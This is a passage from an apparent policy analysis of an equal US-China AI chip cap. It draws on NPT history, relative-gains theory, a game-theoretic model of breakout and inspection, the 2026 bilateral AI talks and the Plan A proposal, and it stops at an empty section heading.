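Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure to agree on a document on the habit of letting one regional dispute decide the outcome, as happened in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Wan, who directs SIPRI's work on weapons of mass destruction, thinks the focus on Iran hid the draft's weaknesses. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war and the reluctance of the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss disarmament.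 Goodman's explanation accounts for the failure to agree, but the draft would have committed the five to very little even if Iran had accepted it.

The failure changed nobody's legal obligations, because the treaty no longer expires. Under the rolling periods that Malaysia wanted, members would have had to decide in 2020 whether to renew it. Instead, the five nuclear-weapon states face their next review in 2031, and they can block anything that comes up before then. Khotcholava found in *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) that members were still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

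### Why India refused and China joined

India had helped to write the memorandum that Resolution 2028 welcomed, but it abstained when the General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968. The IAEA's record of the vote lists 21 abstentions, including India, Brazil and Burma, three of the eight states behind the memorandum. India called the treaty discriminatory because it stopped new states from acquiring nuclear weapons but let existing arsenals grow, and required inspections only of states that had none. India was also concerned about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The treaty would have let China keep its nuclear weapons while barring India from acquiring any.

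India therefore stayed out of the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and openly tested weapons in 1998. It was excluded from most nuclear trade for more than 30 years. In 2008 the supplier governments made an exception for India at America's request, so it now has both the weapons and much of the peaceful technology that other states received for renouncing them. A state on the verge of a capability could conclude that refusing to join such a treaty is eventually to its advantage.

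China also attacked the treaty, calling it a scheme by the two superpowers to protect their monopoly. But because China had tested a bomb in October 1964, it qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty and could join at any time without giving up any warheads or accepting compulsory inspections. It joined in 1992.

The treaty's terms had not improved by the time China joined, but the disadvantages of staying outside had grown. Washington had imposed sanctions over Chinese transfers of sensitive technology to Pakistan and Iran, and had made American nuclear cooperation depend on membership. Chinese leaders also wanted to calm foreign fears about their country's rise. France joined the same year, so China would have been the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty if it had not joined. *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension*, published by the Russian research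 group PIR Center, attributes both decisions to the changed world after the Cold War and a wish for less confrontation.

China kept some of its old criticism after joining. At the 1995 conference its delegate called the treaty "unbalanced in certain aspects" and said that indefinite extension must not make the privilege of the five nuclear-weapon states permanent. China's accession shows that it will sign an agreement it has denounced once it has little to lose by joining and a good deal to lose by refusing. But China joined as one of the five, so its accession is not a precedent for accepting the lower status. If the United States leads in AI methods, an equal chip cap would put China closer to India's position.

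### How far the comparison holds

An open inequality gives the weaker side something to bargain over. Because the NPT divides states into two classes, governments in the lower one could demand Articles IV and VI in exchange and complain when the five nuclear-weapon states did not deliver. An equal chip cap creates no such classes. To seek compensation, a lagging state would first have to show that it was behind in methods, and so admit weakness in public. Nobody can measure such a lag directly, and China may not be behind. However, a lagging state's leaders could defend equal numbers at home far more easily than an article that ranked their country second.

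An equal chip cap also lets the ranking change, because a state that is behind in methods may overtake its rival while the agreement is in force. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently limits nuclear-weapon status to states that tested a nuclear device before 1967.

Most states that renounced nuclear weapons gave up a remote prospect. Many had neither the reactors nor the engineers to build them, and some that did, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel all had enemies nearby and no nuclear guarantee they trusted, and they stayed out of the treaty. Sweden was neutral and had done serious work towards a bomb, but it gave up that work and joined. So a government close to a capability may still renounce it, though Sweden was not competing to be the leading power.

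China is much closer to the frontier in AI than most NPT members were to building a bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. India took six years after the treaty opened for signature to set off its first nuclear explosion. China also has no stronger ally to protect it.

The draft from Scher and colleagues treats countries other than the United States and China much as the NPT treats states without nuclear weapons. They suggest offering these countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for those that need more persuading. China would share control of the agreement with the United States from the start. This distinction is sensible because the nuclear bargain, though a fair model for what to offer a state with no frontier laboratory, is a poor model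 for what to offer the state in second place.

### Promises the leader can postpone

The states without nuclear weapons got least from the promises whose timing the five nuclear-weapon states controlled. BASIC argues that governments now treat the treaty's obligations as separate, so states without the weapons still face demands for restraint while disarmament stalls. It thinks this harms the treaty more than any single crisis. The treaty's wording made it easy to separate the obligations, because inspectors can tell whether a state has missed an 18-month deadline, but nobody can prove that a government has failed to negotiate in good faith.

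The leading state may have honest reasons to delay sharing what it knows. It can't be sure that its rival is complying, and it can't take back knowledge once it has shared it, as Canada learned when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. American negotiators could raise the same concern about training methods, which a rival would keep after leaving the agreement. A vague promise to share protects the leading state from that risk by letting it withhold knowledge, but this also gives the lagging state little reason to rely on the promise.

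Delay would also do more harm in AI than it did in nuclear energy. A reactor design from 1970 was still useful in 1980. If training methods improve threefold a year, a state that receives the leading state's methods two years late is behind by a factor of 9. A state that copies what it can, 6.4 months late, is behind by a factor of 1.8. A promise to share methods therefore helps the lagging state only if the leading state must deliver them sooner than the lagging state would have obtained them anyway.

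An equal cap that took effect immediately would reverse the order of the nuclear bargain. States without nuclear weapons gave up the option to build them at the start and waited for the five to disarm. Under the cap, the leading state would make the larger visible sacrifice first, since it would have to switch off most of its chips, and it could reasonably refuse to give further compensation. But if the agreement let it reduce its chips to the common limit gradually, the reduction would become another promise it could postpone while its rival was already bound. The timetable would need dates and amounts as exact as those for safeguards.

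A fixed term would give the lagging state more leverage than states without nuclear weapons had in 1995. Malaysia could not end the NPT by leaving it, whereas an agreement between two states ends if either refuses to renew. But the leading state could also refuse, and that threat gives the most leverage to the side that could expand faster afterwards. That side would currently be the United States, because American buyers take more than three-quarters of the world's new compute.

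## Testing whether each side would accept

A government deciding whether to sign an equal chip cap would want to know whether it would do better with the cap than without it, and whether it could respond in time if the other side broke the agreement. International relations theory helps with both questions, and an economic model published in November 2026 quantifies the second.

### Absolute and relative gains

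A state's absolute gain from an agreement is what it has with the agreement minus what it would have had without it. Its relative gain is how much more it gains than its rival. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that governments care about both, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this as

utility = own payoff − k × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

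where k measures how much a state minds a gap. A state with k at 0 looks only at its own payoff.

Payoffs for AI are guesses, but an example shows how the formula works. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives each state a value of 1 for surviving the development of advanced AI and a further 4 for full control of its strategic benefits, which the two states may share. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if both race and 10% if both stop. Suppose the leading state expects 80% of the control without a cap and 50% with one, and suppose the cap reduces the risk as much as stopping would. The payoffs, excluding development costs, are as follows.

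| | Without the cap | With the cap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 0.6 × (1 + 3.2) = 2.52 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 2.70 | 0.18 |
| Lagging state | 0.6 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.08 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 2.70 | 1.62 |

Both states gain, but the lagging state gains nine times as much, and the leading state loses its advantage of 1.44 over its rival. By Grieco's formula, the leading state therefore refuses if k, its sensitivity to gaps in gains, is above 0.125. The lagging state accepts at any value of k.

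Whether the leading state would accept the cap depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks a race is. If it puts the risk below about 36%, it does better by racing, even if it doesn't care what its rival gets. It also does better by racing if the cap cuts the risk only from 40% to 30%, which is plausible because a cap would let both states keep developing AI. The lagging state gains from the cap in all these cases.

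In this example, the lead in methods behind the objection makes the agreement easier to reach, because it makes the cap more attractive to the leading state. If better methods let the leading state keep 60% of the control under the cap, it would accept at any race risk above 27%. The lagging state's payoff would fall to 2.34, still more than twice what it gets without the cap.

The lagging state has more reason to refuse a cap if it expects to overtake the leader. Suppose its government thinks it would win 60% of the control without a cap and 40% with one. It would then sign only if it put the risk of a race above 31%. If both governments put the risk at 25%, and one expected 80% of the control without a cap while the other expected 60%, both would refuse. Their forecasts can't both be right, but each government could act on its own.

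Robert Powell replied to Grieco in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a state can worry about gaps without disliking them for their own sake. A gap matters mainly when the state ahead could use it to attack or coerce the other without unacceptable losses. By this reasoning, k would be small for AI that handles invoices and large for AI that could disable an enemy's defences. Governments would therefore be least willing to let a rival catch up in the capabilities that make a race most dangerous.

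### How long the lagging state needs to catch up

Gan models a mutual pause in which both states stop improving their AI but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the lagging state secretly resumes work, the leading state must find out and restart before its rival catches up. Gan treats the time the lagging state needs to catch up, minus any delay in the leading state's restart, as the response window.

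In his model the lagging state advances in two ways:

rate of progress = own research + δ × gap

The second term is diffusion. Each month the lagging state copies a fixed share, δ, of what only the leading state knows, so copying slows as the gap closes.

Suppose a lagging state is six months behind and keeping pace, making 0.2 months of progress a month from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If the leading state stops, the gap starts to close, but copying slows as the gap narrows. Once the gap has halved, copying contributes only 0.4 months of progress a month, and the lagging state's total falls from 1 to 0.6. Closing the full six-month gap takes about 12 months.

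Gan took these two inputs, six months behind and 12 months to catch up, from the AI Futures Project and chose the model's other parameters to fit them. In his full version, where research also speeds up as AI improves, they imply that the lagging state gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. In a simpler version with constant speeds, this share depends heavily on the size of the lead. With the same 12-month catch-up, copying would account for 94% of progress if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight.

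The model's results for later start dates are more useful. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and works faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap between the two states hasn't changed.

### How much inspection would deter a breach

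Gan then asks whether each state would comply and whether both would pay for the inspections needed. He assigns each state these payoffs, which now include development costs.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Without inspection each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up racing. With inspection, a cheat that is caught in time gets 1.0 because its rival restarts. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught reaches

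(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

Gan assumes that inspectors catch cheats at random, at an average rate of m a month. For a 32% chance of catching a cheat within w months, m must be at least 0.383/w, which is the deterrence bound. For a 12-month window, the minimum rate is 0.032 a month, or an average wait of 31 months.

The inspection rate also has an upper bound, because each state must prefer the agreement to racing. Inspection lowers each state's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two bounds are equal when the window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the inspections needed to deter cheating would lower each state's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

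In the main example, the window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months. If the leading state needs two months to restart, the limit is 10.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test, calls for a five-year pause.

Deterrence of this kind would not reassure a defence ministry. At the minimum rate of inspection, a state that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% within a 12-month window would take about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the highest rate either state would accept. Gan's condition shows only that cheating is not worth the risk for a government that values the outcomes as he assumes.

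The leading state's threat to restart must also be credible. In the main example it is, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has a payoff of 0.6. Gan also uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which is much more dangerous than those payoffs assume. A race from the start then has an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leading state would rather let a breach succeed than race. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and an agreement is possible from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible at once, but cooperation is worth so little that an agreement fails almost immediately. A leading state may thus refuse an agreement if it thinks a race is fairly safe, and may fail to deter its rival if both know it thinks a race would very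 likely end in catastrophe.

### What equal chips do to the response window

The rival in the main example is much weaker than China. It does only as much research of its own as a state could with 1.7% of the leading state's compute, and gets the rest by copying. Gan also tests stronger rivals, each six months behind and facing the same inspection costs.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research, relative to the leading state's | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement possible until |
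|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| none | 0.71 | 6.0 months | never |
| none | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 months | never |

In the model, research rises with the square root of compute. If China has a ninth of America's compute, it does a third as much research of its own, which puts it between the second and third rows. It would catch up in about eight and a half months, and an agreement would be possible for roughly the first six months. Equal chips would move China to the bottom row, and any copying would shorten the 4.4 months further.

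The chips that make an equal cap attractive to the lagging state also let that state catch up faster after a breach. The leading state would therefore have to inspect about 2.7 times as intensively as in the main example, even though the agreement gives it less.

Halving the cost of inspection would cut the shortest workable window from 6.89 months to 3.45, making even the equal-compute case possible at the start. By Gan's formula, it would last only about five months, because both states' chip stocks would still be growing.

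A chip cap would stop the growth in compute. If the two states paused development and also froze their chip totals at the same level, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 5.1 months, which would not shrink over time. That is still too short at his original inspection cost, but it is long enough at half that cost, and the agreement would then no longer expire because of growing compute. Under a cap without a pause, however, better methods could shorten the catch-up time again even if both sides kept to the cap.

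A longer lead at signing would also help. If the rival has equal compute and there is no diffusion, an agreement at the original cost requires a lead of at least 11.6 months. The Institute for Progress estimate suggests that the American lead would be about 13 months without distillation. That lead gives a window of 7.3 months, which is just enough for an agreement.

If the two states had equal models as well as equal chips, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating state ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible at the original cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

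Gan assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, costs the leading state its strategic position. In the main example, however, the lagging state cheats throughout a 36-month pause and the leading state is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It restarts on schedule with far more compute and gets there in month 39.6. If only that finish matters, cheating gives the lagging state no decisive advantage, and the leading state has less to fear than the 6.89-month threshold implies.

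### The breach the lagging state would fear

Gan derives the time the lagging state needs to catch up, but he assumes that a breakout by the leading state would take 12 months to become decisive. That assumption matters most to a government in Beijing. When he lets this window shrink as compute grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

Under an equal chip cap, the leading state might have a quicker way to break out. Suppose it starts with nine times its rival's chips and complies by putting eight-ninths of them in storage. If it switches them back on, it has nine times its rival's compute and, by the square-root rule, does three times as much research. It then gains two months on its rival every month, so it opens a 12-month lead in six months, less than the 6.89 months an agreement needs. If it had started with only 3.1 times as many chips, the same lead would take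 about 16 months.

China would probably notice if its rival switched stored chips back on, because large data centres are hard to hide. But China would have no stored chips of its own to switch on, so it could do little in response even if it noticed early. A state that destroyed its surplus chips could not exceed the cap this way, but it would also be slower to respond if its rival broke the cap.

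The problem is worse when the states expect unequal shares of control from a race. In Gan's main example, each state expects half. If the lagging state instead expects 20%, as in the earlier example, its payoff from racing is only 0.28, less than the 0.6 it gets by doing nothing. Its threat to race in response to a breach would not be credible, so inspection could not deter the leading state. With these payoffs, a state benefits from carrying out its threat only if it expects more than a third of the control.

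Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports any particular value for survival or control, and the inspection cost of 27 is equally arbitrary. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both governments believe what they find. The dates in the model are therefore illustrations, but the direction of the effects is more reliable. The closer two rivals are in compute, the less time each has and the more they must spend on inspection.

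### Shifting power and the risks of inspection

Powell's later article, *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives another reason the leading state might refuse even a cap that passes both tests on the day of signing. When power is about to shift quickly, the state that is losing ground can't rely on what its rival promises to do once it is stronger, so it may prefer to act while it still has the advantage. A cap that took the chip ratio from 9:1 to 1:1 would shift power very quickly, and American negotiators could reasonably ask what would stop China from demanding more afterwards. Gan points out that the shift is harder to see in a pause, because the gap between models stays the same while each state's ability to break out grows.

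An agreement also needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but the same transparency can expose a state's weaknesses to an enemy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this dilemma has prevented most arms control. They find evidence of it in the rivalry between the great powers before 1939, the Cold War and the inspections of Iraq after 1991.

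Gan's inspection cost covers only resources, so the danger of exposing sensitive information must be added to it. In his main example, the cost could rise by 74% before an agreement became impossible at the start. For rivals with equal compute, it would have to fall by more than a third to make an agreement possible. An American government would worry that inspectors might copy training code, and a Chinese government would worry that a list of its data centres would show an attacker what to target. Counting chips reveals much less than reading code does. On this point an equal cap has an advantage over a pause or a research ban, which inspectors could hardly check without looking at what developers run.

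### What Beijing has said and done

The first official talks, held in Geneva in 2024, gave little sign that China wanted limits. The Los Angeles Times, which interviewed four people who attended, reported that the Chinese delegation treated American warnings about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing sees any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". This is an American official's reading of Chinese motives, but it fits what the delegation did. But later that year, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

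In Geneva in 2024, China complained about export controls, which limit the number of chips it can buy. The complaint matters here because an equal cap would help China on chip numbers. A cap that left the controls in place would be a different offer, since China would be allowed to own chips it could not buy.

The same newspaper describes a suspicion on the American side that Beijing could plead that it is behind in AI to win better terms. It did so in past negotiations over trade and cyberattacks, and Washington later regretted what it agreed to. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in highly capable AI as it claims. He notes that leaders of its top laboratories have complained about their lack of compute, and that some have said they may never catch up.

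The critics' suspicion that China would seek limits because it is behind is hard to reconcile with the objection that it would refuse an equal cap for the same reason. Both could be right if the suspicion concerns China's lag in chips and the objection concerns its lag in methods. China's chip shortage is large and well documented, while its lag in methods is neither, so the critics have the better argument about a chip cap. But a motive to seek a cap doesn't show that accepting one would hurt the United States.

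Others think China wants something different. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing sees several races and cares most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Sullivan also thought Chinese leaders were less interested than Americans in AI that matches people at every task. If that is true, China would care less about slowing the race to build such AI, and would judge a cap mainly by how many chips it left for everyday use. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment mentioned a rival theory in Washington that China's talk of applications hides a secret programme.

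By November 2026, China was responding much more warmly than it had to the Americans in Geneva. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xi's statement does not commit China to anything an inspector could count.

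The alternative to an agreement was getting worse for China. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The American rules of November 2026 could cut off both. If China lost both sources entirely, a US-to-China compute ratio of 9 would rise to about 15. If Beijing cares about absolute gains, that should make an equal cap more attractive.

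It could also make Beijing trust Washington less. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules broke understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. It then extended its own suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. A ministry researcher, Zhou Mi, said China had "many options" if it decided to act later. Xi also has reason to avoid a quarrel before a party congress in 2027. So China appears willing to wait, and it has its own ways to make the lack of an agreement worse for the United States.

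### What Washington has said and done

The Straits Times reported that after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories must stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. An equal cap would require the United States to give up its lead in chips, the advantage he was most confident of.

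VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that it needs careful watching. Before Trump's May visit to China, Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw it as a winner-take-all race. In Grieco's terms, a government with that belief has a very high k. Washington has since agreed to talks, but there is less evidence that it has stopped seeing AI as such a race.

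In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Trump's confidence that the US is ahead gives him more freedom to approve discussions. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Trump is willing to talk because he believes the US is ahead, he may be unwilling to discuss anything that would end that lead.

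Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a safety argument for keeping the lead, which is that denying China chips would give democracies more time to develop AI carefully. Gan's model gives this some support. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the lagging state's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. But Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back, so it would benefit commercially whether or not anyone used the extra time for safety. Beijing would also have good reason to see a longer American lead as the trap Sullivan described.

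The model also supports trading part of the lead for an agreement while the leading state's response window is still long. In Gan's simulation, the leading state can pause alone for at most 12 months before its rival overtakes it, but a mutual pause can last longer. A state that wants to use its lead to buy time therefore has reason to negotiate early, provided the other side will comply.

### The dialogue of 2026

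The two governments opened a new round of talks on AI in September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York for the first AI dialogue held as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. The next meeting was due by November.

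Both sides described an agenda for it. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed three subjects:

- a shared way of classifying risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard

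Bessent's list was narrower. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the two countries to work together on risks and avoid misunderstandings while still competing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

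The dialogue between officials was separate from the presidents' meeting. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the dialogue. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) described it as still due that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, and proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. There is no confirmation that the officials met on the 27th, so only the planned agenda is known.

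Neither side's agenda included national chip totals, and no official from either government appears to have proposed capping them at an equal level. Neither government has publicly accepted or refused such a cap. The incident channel could still matter to a later cap, because a state that detects a possible breach needs a quick way to ask for an explanation. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay in responding shortens a workable agreement by eight months.

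## Choosing what to offer the lagging state

If the lagging state is behind mainly in chips, an equal cap is already generous to it, so the leading state need not offer anything more. Compensation, which could take several forms, becomes necessary when the lagging state is also behind in methods, or when it expects to overtake the leading state in chips.

| Concession | What the lagging state gets | What it costs the leading state | Can inspectors check delivery? | Can the leading state take it back? |
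|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips than its rival | more training and experiments | compute, and time to respond to a breach | yes, by counting | only if the chips need its permission to run |
| Shared methods | the same efficiency per chip | its lead in methods | partly, by reproducing results | no |
| Access to its models | the use of better AI | answers that can train rival models | partly | yes, unless it hands over the weights |
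| A share of economic gains | money | money | yes, if the sum is fixed | future payments only |
| Relief from export controls | chips to fill its allowance | its main hold over its rival | yes | future sales only |
| Limits on research | a rival that improves more slowly | some of its own progress | poorly | yes, by resuming research |
| A fixed term with reviews | a way out | certainty about the future | yes | no |

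The leading state wants to be able to withdraw a concession if the lagging state cheats or leaves, but the lagging state will put little value on a concession that can be withdrawn overnight. A pledge not to fortify Pacific islands helped Japan accept a lower naval limit in 1922. Bases take years to build, so Japan would have had warning if the pledge were broken. Few concessions in AI would give as much warning.

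### More chips for the lagging state

Extra chips could in principle cancel a lead in methods exactly. Suppose the two states may hold 10 million AI chips between them, and the leading state's methods are 1.5 times as efficient. If the lagging state gets 6 million chips and the leading state 4 million, their effective compute is equal:

4 million × 1.5 = 6 million × 1

For any lead in methods,

lagging state's share of the chips = lead in methods / (1 + lead in methods)

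The formula needs an estimate of the lead, and there isn't a good one. The calculations for the United States and China gave results from 0.2 to 1.8, which would entitle China to between 1.7 million and 6.4 million of the 10 million chips. With a range that wide, negotiators couldn't agree which state should have the larger share.

If an agreement depended on this estimate, both governments would also have reason to distort it, which would make the lead in methods even harder to measure. The lagging state would get more chips if its methods looked poor, so it could hold back its best models and stop publishing its best ideas. The leading state could also keep its best models in-house to make its methods look ordinary.

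A chip ratio that offsets the lead in methods today would become inadequate as the lead grew. If the two states progress separately at the rates used earlier, threefold a year for the leading state and 2.5-fold for the lagging one, a lead of 1.5 times grows to 3.7 times in five years. The 6:4 split would then leave the leading state with 2.5 times its rival's effective compute, and equalizing effective compute would require giving the lagging state 7.9 million chips.

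The spread of methods would upset the balance in the other direction. If the leading state's methods leaked completely under a 6:4 split, both states would be equally efficient, and the lagging state would have 1.5 times its rival's effective compute. The leading state would then have to ask for chips back from a rival that had just become stronger than it was. Under equal caps, the same leak would only bring the two states level. A negotiator who accepts a 6:4 split should therefore watch for the lagging state's models matching its rival's when both use the same amount of training compute, because the extra chips would then no longer be making up for weaker methods.

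A safer version would give the lagging state extra chips that are good for serving customers but poor for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange a lot of data, while a model that answers questions only takes in and sends out text. Engineers could connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything outside. The groups could still serve text models, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code.

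This might suit China if, as some observers think, it cares most about spreading AI through its economy. But chips meant for serving customers could still help develop models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of attempted answers as text, which can be sent over a slow link, so these chips could generate training material for a model elsewhere. They could also run AI systems that do research. Inspectors might suspect such uses if the chips were always busy but the companies that owned them had few customers.

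### Shared methods in Plan A

If the leading state shared its methods, there would be no lead in methods to compensate for. The most detailed proposal for such sharing is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

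Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes how the two states take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that both can audit. Companies keep training models, but under a capability ceiling that both states raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the most gifted humans and spend the following years working out how to make more powerful AI safe.

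Under Plan A, companies may investigate new training methods but must publish them. This weakens the motive to race for discoveries, since a company can't keep them to itself. A consortium of governments decides which methods are too dangerous to use. It also steers developers towards progress through larger training runs rather than better algorithms, since nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it has spread.

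Plan A divides chips unequally. According to Forethought's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would have 35% of the world's working compute in 2040, China 20% and all other countries 45%. The United States would therefore have 1.75 times China's compute, and about 1.75 times its effective compute because both would use the same published methods.

An equal cap that left the United States with a 1.8-fold lead in methods would produce almost the same gap as Plan A. But Plan A's gap would come from chips, which Chinese inspectors could count and Chinese diplomats could try to renegotiate, while China could only estimate a gap that came from methods. A lagging state might reasonably prefer Plan A, though its leaders would have to defend unequal chip numbers at home.

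Companies required to publish their methods could easily cheat. A paper can describe a method correctly but leave out the details that make it work, and some advantages, such as large collections of training tasks, don't fit in a paper. One check is to repeat part of a declared training run in a data centre both states trust, a technique that Scher and Thiergart discuss for other purposes. If the lagging state's engineers followed the published methods and repeatedly needed much more compute than the original developer reported, the leading state would be withholding something. Companies would also have to publish the methods before the lagging state could have copied them anyway.

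Some readers want the two governments to share methods without publishing them. One proposed in the comments on *AI 2040* that each country keep officials and researchers inside the other's laboratories while both restrict what researchers may publish. Another replied that if someone then found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. Publishing the method would let more countries do the same, but the public would know that it existed.

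### Friedman's dilemma

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that make Plan A attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. China would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection can't solve this, because it only shows whether each side is keeping its promises, and the disagreement is over what to promise.

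Friedman reports that the people who proposed the plan individually give it only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and give the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He also thinks they treat Chinese indifference to superintelligence as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that exposed their research to foreigners.

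The dilemma is real, but it would rule out a bargain only if every gain for one state were an equal loss for the other. When a race could end in catastrophe for both, the leading state may do better by giving up part of its lead. In the previous section's worked example, an equal cap benefits a leading state that puts the risk from a race above about 36%. Friedman accepts that both governments could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI. His disagreement with Plan A therefore depends largely on how much each government fears it relative to the other, and Washington's recent behaviour supports him on that.

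The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see any need for an agreement. It puts the US lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, robots and many other industries. A confident rising power may not believe that being a few months behind in AI threatens it with defeat. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more, since the party falling behind generally has more reason to want one.

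That is a fair reply about either state alone, but both have to want the agreement at the same time. They are most likely to do so when they are nearly level and each fears losing, which is also when they have the least time to respond to a breach in Gan's model.

The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a promising discovery in 2031 about AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic expects governments to refuse an agreement that leaves so much to threats, and thinks any procedure acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable to the other. The scenario's author replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, that even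 muddling through with full transparency would improve on the present, and that he would welcome a better design.

The episode should worry a lagging state in particular, because China publishes a discovery that might have put it ahead and then loses the right to use it. Shared methods would help China while it was behind but could take away its chance to overtake.

### The dry tinder problem

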